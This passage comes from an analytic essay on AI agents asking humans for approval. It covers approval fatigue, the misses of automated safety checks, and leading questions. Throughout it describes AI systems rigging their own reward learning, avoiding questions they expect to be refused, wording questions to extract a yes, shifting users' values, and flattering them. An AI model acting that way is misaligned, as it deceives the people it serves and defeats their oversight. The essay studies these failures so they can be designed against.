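An AI can still be right to ask about dinner. If she is still more than about 69.7% accurate after fifty questions, asking everything is better than asking only about permanent bliss. The AI also usually can't be sure that a grave question is coming. If there is a one in ten chance that it will need her judgment on permanent bliss before she has rested, the small questions lose 2.1 on average and gain 15. They are a mistake only if that chance is above 15/21, or about 71%. If the grave question were worth a hundred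 times as much, they would be a mistake at any chance above about 0.7%.

When the AI can choose the order, it should ask the serious question first, and it can let the person answer after a night's sleep. At the earlier rate, which multiplies all value by 0.9 for each year of delay, waiting one night loses about 0.02. A surgical robot can't wait overnight with a patient on the table.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this kind of planning to share work with a human expert. For each image in a series, the system either classifies it or hands it to her. Her accuracy depends on how many images she has been handed so far. One example expert starts at 80% accuracy, improves to 95% as she warms up, and then declines towards 50%. The designers set a minimum and a maximum for her share of the work,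 and the system learns which images to give her at each stage.

Zhang and colleagues report that a system that allows for changes in an expert's performance was more accurate than systems that assume an expert never changes, for the same division of work between the AI and the expert. They tested it on simulated experts, so the result supports planning for fatigue but can't show how quickly real people tire. If real people also warm up as they answer, asking a few easy questions before a serious one might help.

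### How carefully people answer

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had usually asked users to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

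Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change that replaces most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered fifty requests by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

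A catch rate measures only the share of bad requests that people stop, while answer accuracy also covers how often they accept good ones. Someone who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, but an agent would learn nothing from her answers. The 5% is a catch rate, so it can't replace the 80% or 60% accuracy in the bliss example.

Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue during the session is probably not the main problem either. Asking them less often would probably not have raised the share who caught the command far above 17%. They may already have been in the habit of approving, or trusted the test environment to be harmless.

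In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate may not be a sign of inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or the plans may be wrong more often.

Programmers' accounts suggest that inattention is at least part of the explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee who checked each request called it "exhausting", and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

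Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Half of all respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but also that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

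However, 76.6% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This counts against the fifty-question example, because an offer of permanent bliss is hard to mistake for a routine request. But Anthropic's testers let through clearly dangerous commands, perhaps because these appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones. A serious question should at least look different from the routine ones around it.

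### Answers that come too late

An agent that waits for a reply delays the task, while one that carries on may build on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value when the agent carries on without it. They used 84 task descriptions, each missing a piece of information, and supplied that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that a fully informed agent would normally take. The missing piece could be the goal, such as what kind of report to produce, or an input, such as which data to use. The agents could not ask for it.

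The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the answer arrived | Tool tasks, goal missing | Tool tasks, input missing | Code repair, goal missing | Code repair, input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
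| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal after a tenth of the steps was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. That fits the code repairs better than the tool tasks, where an answer at 30% added only three points. They also conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the code repairs even an answer at 90% helped. Each column is based on only about 20 to 30 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

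Late answers also waste work. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the share of earlier steps that a fully informed agent would have skipped rose from 0% to 21.7% as the answer came later. This share is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those steps taught the agent something useful.

Agents often ask too late or not at all. In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three older models choose whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, first asking about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

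Data from everyday use are somewhat more encouraging about whether agents ask on the right tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 13% of stops are to clarify a vague request and 11% are to get approval for an action. But these percentages rely on Claude's own classification of the reasons, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

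### Ways to ask less

Designers can limit how many questions an AI asks. A limit of ten a day would probably keep the person in the fifty-question example from tiring. But if the AI used all ten on dinner and errands, it would gain 3 and be unable to ask about permanent bliss, which it would then accept based on its own estimate. It could hold some questions in reserve, but it would have to guess how many serious choices were coming.

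Limiting questions by subject works better. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask about once every 125 actions, which is still 80 questions a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions daily. Nearly half of the actions in the data were software engineering, and other kinds of work may involve more irreversible actions.

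For reversible actions, the agent can act and let the person object. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work this way. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Letting the person object avoids many questions, but it fails if they aren't watching.

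Batching reduces interruptions. Suppose each interruption adds 0.2 to a person's burden, and reading and answering each question adds another 0.05. Fifty separate questions then add 12.5, while five batches of ten add 3.5. But the person still has to answer all fifty, so batching may do little for her accuracy, and a long form makes it easy to approve everything at once. Timing is also difficult. If the agent saves its questions for the end of the day, some answers will come too late. If it asks everything at the start, some of the questions will never matter, as when the reward learner asks Alice about every possible kitchen accident before it starts cooking.

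A single question about a plan can replace dozens about separate steps, and it comes early, when an answer about goals is most useful. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them. But an agent can do things the plan doesn't mention. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said that an agent had misunderstood the task and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Reading a plan could prevent many of the misunderstandings, but it can't prevent changes beyond the plan unless the agent notices and asks again. Asking about the plan doesn't reduce the number of questions in the case of permanent bliss, because that plan has only one step.

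Standing rules let a person settle a class of questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

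The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The rule-writers also let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 40% for people who decided every case. This was mostly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

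The rule-writers approved 67% of the unwanted actions that reached them, whereas people who saw every action approved 40%. This doesn't fit the idea that people answer better when they get fewer questions. But the two groups judged different sets of actions, because the rule-writers saw only the ones they had marked "ask". Eighteen requests are also probably too few to exhaust anyone.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule also covers cases its author never thought of. For example, someone who told an AI to do anything that made her happier without asking would have authorised it to make her permanently blissful, without having considered that possibility.

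Yan proposes that an AI could instead suggest narrower rules based on what a person keeps approving, and ask her to confirm them. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the person is tired. This is a particular danger for an AI that is learning her values, because it could treat fifty approvals given out of fatigue as strong evidence of what she wants.

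Software can also screen the requests and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. In the August test, Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check missed. But they had to review one request after another, and might have looked more closely if the check had sent them only a few.

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, agrees that screening is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11%. Real cases may be harder to screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.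 For example, it might take approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

A check for irreversible actions would probably flag permanent bliss and refer the question to the person. She would not yet be tired of answering questions if the AI had handled the dinner and the errands without asking her. But if the check made the same mistake about consent, the AI might never ask her about permanent bliss, because she had once said that she wanted to be content for the rest of her life.

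## How a question can steer its answer

An AI that asks about permanent bliss still has to decide how to ask. It could ask, "Would you like to be happy for the rest of your life?" or "Would you enter a state that you can never leave?" Both questions describe the same offer, but the first will probably get more yeses. The AI could also influence the answer by leaving out "not yet" as an option, asking at the end of a miserable week, or choosing the person most likely to agree. Asking is therefore an action with its own effects, and an AI that plans ahead can choose its questions based on the answers it expects.

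### Three effects of asking

Suppose Alice dislikes curry, and her assistant asks, "You'd like curry tonight, wouldn't you?" She may say yes to be polite, giving a biased report of a settled view. If the assistant asks whether she wants a robot to choose her clothes, and she has never thought about it, the question may create her view. Months of conversation may also change what she values, so that she sincerely gives an answer she would once have rejected.

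The AI can, at least in principle, correct a biased report of a view she already held, but if the question created the view, there is no earlier one to recover. A lasting change in her values is the hardest to detect, because her honest answers to later questions will all fit the new values. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) makes a related distinction between "feedback gaming", which means getting users to give good feedback that doesn't reflect their interests, and "tampering", which means changing something deeper, such as their values.

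Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, found signs of biased reports in a survey of 1,800 people in the United States. For one group, a chatbot assigned each free-text answer to a category and asked whether the category was right. Respondents said yes 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot only 61% to 91% of the time. The coders also put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", which respondents chose less than 5% of the time.

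People know better than a coder what they meant, which may explain part of this gap. But Barari and colleagues attribute it to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to a survey question regardless of its content. When people were asked why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, they rejected the chatbot's choice of category about 4% of the time. If the coders were right, that choice was wrong a third of the time, so people caught at most about 11% of the errors. If someone rejected 11% of bad bliss offers and no good ones, her answer would be worth 50 × 0.11 = 5.5, compared with 21 from the person who is 80% accurate.

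A question can also change what someone believes. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested misleading questions in witness interviews. The rate of false memories was 21.6% when a survey asked the questions, 26.8% with a scripted chatbot, and 36.4% with a generative chatbot, which could also tell witnesses that their answers were correct. A week later, the rate for the generative chatbot was 36.8%. When a question creates a preference, nobody can check it against what happened, as an investigator can with a memory.

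An AI can shift people's priorities even when it isn't arguing for a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another. For each, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, some discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same models. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

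Even so, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. That is reassuring about people's long-term values, but not about irreversible choices. Someone who accepts permanent bliss while her priorities have briefly shifted can't undo the choice when they shift back.

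The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and four with one that talked about neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings of the more serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. For the milder acts, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

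This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. The neutral conversations don't rule out this drift as the explanation, because they covered both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do rule it out. But the sample was small and young, and people can change their judgment about one manager without changing their values.

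### When the learner can choose the lesson

An AI may have a reason to produce such effects on purpose. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that pursues its goal while still learning what that goal is. Their example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will treat either parent's answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the child scores 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

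A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts that the agent cannot change, so that asking merely reveals them. It is riggable if the agent's plan affects, on average, which goal it ends up with. More exactly, let h be a complete record of what the agent does and observes, and let P(h | π) be the probability of that record under plan π. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

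Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every plan π. Otherwise it is riggable.

If the child knows that the parents agree, but not what they agree on, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent gives the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

A riggable learner can do worse on every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right.

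| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if banking is the right goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is the right goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child ends up with | Banking | Medicine |
| Score by that goal | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more reward under either goal. But the child asks the mother, because it compares a reward of 9 under one goal with a reward of 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never takes a guaranteed loss of reward like this. Some riggable processes don't lead to such a loss either, but each of them would if the same answers led to suitably different goals.

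An agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

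Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents that had to walk to a parent to ask. When both parents would have said medicine, the agent never asked. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored itself 4.9. Its true score, under the goal either parent would have given it, was −0.1. An AI that expects people to refuse permanent bliss could likewise have a reason not to ask them.

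### What a leading question gains

Suppose the AI can ask about permanent bliss in two ways. A leading question gets a yes 99% of the time, whether the offer is good or bad, while a neutral question always gets a correct answer.

If the AI's designers define what is good for the person by her answer, every yes is worth +100. The leading question then scores 0.99 × 100 = 99. The neutral question gets a yes only when the offer is good, so it scores 95.

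The result is different if her answer is evidence of a fact that was settled before the AI spoke. The AI now learns nothing from the leading question, since she would probably say yes in either case. It can only act on its own estimate, which is worth 45. The neutral question is still worth 95.

| | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer defines what is good | 99 | 95 |
| Her answer is evidence of a fixed fact | 45 | 95 |

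If there is a fixed fact, the AI that treats her answer as a definition makes the same mistake as the child. The leading question gets her 99 on average when the offer is good and −990 when it is bad, while the neutral question gets her 100 and 0. The AI prefers the leading question even though it is worse for her in both cases.

Some doubt about whether her answer is a definition can remove the AI's incentive to lead her. An AI that acts only after a yes would have to be about 93% sure that her answer is a definition before the leading question scored higher. This threshold falls as the neutral question becomes less reliable. If the neutral question gets a correct answer only 80% of the time, it scores 77 when her answer is a definition and 66 when it is evidence. The leading question then scores higher once the AI is about 49% sure that her answer is a definition.

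Developers create a similar incentive when they train language models on users' approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with their users. They asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again, so a model trained on such ratings would learn to flatter.

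The models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with the writer. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. These experiments show that people's approval is a poor definition of what is good for them, but they don't show that a model flatters in order to get good ratings.

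### Is there a fixed fact to find?

The case for the neutral question assumes that the person already has a preference for it to reveal. Alice disliked curry before anyone asked her about dinner, but she may never have considered permanent bliss, and people may judge unfamiliar options less accurately. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people often form their preferences while interacting with an AI, so designers can't simply match its behaviour to preferences that already exist.

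There could still be a fact about what she would conclude after careful, informed thought. If every fair discussion would lead her to reject a state she can't leave, then her answer is no, even if she has never considered the question. But suppose there are ten equally fair ways to discuss the offer, and six would lead her to accept and four to refuse. Then there is no yes or no for the AI to discover, though it can still learn that her view depends on how the discussion goes. If the choice is irreversible, the AI should treat this as a reason to hold off, since a single yes would mostly reflect which discussion the AI chose.

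Even when someone has settled values, an AI may be able to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of judging outcomes can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone is worth 0. An AI that maximizes the total of his satisfaction at each step therefore converts him, although he never wanted this.

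Using only Bob's original values would protect him but could harm someone else. In another example, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original values would push him into that life and keep him in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find a flaw in each. Five of them show the range.

| Values the AI uses to judge its actions | What can go wrong |
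|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | It converts Bob, because he will approve later |
| Those the person holds at the end | It converts Bob even faster, because his first objection no longer counts |
| Those the person held at the start | It traps Derek, and it prevents changes of mind that a person would have been right to make |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | It can still trap Derek, and it does not help people improve their values |
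| All the values the person could come to hold | It often has to do nothing |

The last goal, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by her own values, as if the AI had done nothing. This rules out permanent bliss if she could, however improbably, come to value the freedom to leave above everything else, because that version of her would object. The rule is safe here, but it would also stop a teacher from introducing a student to music that she might have grown up to dislike.

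### Making questions harder to rig

Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the AI a goal it can't influence. They imagine the goal is written in an envelope. If someone sealed the envelope an hour ago, the AI can learn what it says but can't change it. If someone will write the goal in an hour's time, the AI can influence the writer or write the goal itself. A third possibility is to tell the AI to pursue whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. The AI could still tamper with the real envelope, but would gain nothing, because that would not change what the person would have written.

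In their simulations, the agent that used this kind of hypothetical answer neither asked needless questions nor refused to ask. But the designers had to specify in advance whose answer counted. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Preventing such changes would conflict with another safety measure, which is letting people correct an AI that has learned the wrong thing.

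For permanent bliss, there may be no hypothetical answer to estimate, because nobody would have made the offer if the AI had never been switched on. Designers could instead have the AI estimate what a person would say if a stranger with no interest in the result read her a fixed description. The AI would have no reason to lead her, because its conversation with her could not change that hypothetical answer. Its estimates could be wrong, but people could check them by having a stranger read the description to a random sample of people.

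A simpler safeguard is to separate whoever writes the question from whoever gains from a yes. An AI whose designers score it by how many people accept permanent bliss should not write the question, choose when to ask it, or decide who answers. This removes the motive to steer but not all steering, since the chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted participants' values despite having no stake in them. A second AI may not correct the first, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction.

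Asking in several ways can reveal some of the bias that remains. Suppose half of all people say yes to any question about permanent bliss, while the other half answer correctly. If the AI asks only "Do you want to enter?" and acts on a yes, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.025 × 1000 = 70. If it also asks "Do you want to stay as you are?", the people who say yes to everything contradict themselves. The AI can then act on the consistent answers and wait a year with everyone else. Waiting was worth 63 in the earlier example, so the total rises to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 63 = 79. If the AI asked only the first question and still wanted to use waiting, it would have to make everyone who said yes wait, for a total of about 74.

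The AI must count all the answers, and someone else should choose the wordings and how many to use before the AI starts asking. Suppose a person would be right to refuse but says yes by mistake 20% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, an AI that keeps rephrasing the question has an 89% chance of getting at least one yes in ten attempts. Using different wordings also doesn't help if they all leave out the same fact. If ten descriptions of contentment never mention that it would be permanent, even consistent answers won't show whether she would accept permanent contentment.

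Warning people about a flattering AI appears to do little to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation, and the more explicit banners warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The warnings may still have a small benefit, because the study could not rule out an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations on how right people felt, slightly more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen as the smallest effect worth detecting.

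Designers might also try to make the AI short-sighted, so that it has no reason to change someone's values over weeks for a later reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. An AI that optimizes only for the next click may choose misleading headlines that one with a longer horizon would avoid, because readers eventually stop trusting them. A leading question also brings an immediate reward, so even a completely short-sighted AI would have a reason to ask it.

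### Informing and manipulating

An AI can't avoid influencing someone by saying as little as possible. If it tells her that permanent bliss has no exit, she may become less likely to accept it, and if it leaves this out, she may become more likely to. Telling her is clearly informing her, but leaving it out is misleading even if everything the AI says is true.

Measuring how much people's views change doesn't show whether they were manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asks people for their views on public policy, finance or health before and after they talk to a model. It calls the change "persuasive efficacy", because a shift may come from honest persuasion or manipulation. For example, someone who had pictured permanent bliss as a long holiday might change her mind completely after one accurate sentence explaining that she could never leave.

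Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's conversion could also describe a change that seems desirable, so the structure of the choice doesn't settle the matter either. A student may resent practising the piano at first and later be glad that a teacher insisted. Education and therapy are valuable partly because they change people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their present values could prevent the experiences through which values often change. An AI that refused to influence people at all would therefore also do harm.

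A better test is how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from others that it might ignore. A view someone reaches after considering all the relevant information should count for more than one she gave earlier. By this standard, an AI can legitimately change her answer by telling her about the missing exit, but not by asking her on the worst evening of her life, even if it tells her everything. The test is harder to apply when two honest explanations emphasise different things and lead to different answers.

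To test whether an AI words its questions to get a particular answer, designers could reward one copy for acceptances and another for refusals, then compare the questions they write. If the first writes about happiness and the second about imprisonment, the rewards are shaping the questions. If both write the same balanced description, that is good evidence against deliberate steering, although the description could still have a slant that neither reward produced.

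A person's contentment after entering can't show whether the AI misled her, so any check has to come before she enters. She could hear the case against the offer from someone who gains nothing from her answer, then decide some days after her last conversation with the AI. The delay gives a temporary shift in her priorities time to fade, though it can't undo a lasting one. If she says yes only on days when she has talked to the AI, her answer is not yet a good enough basis for a choice she can't reverse.
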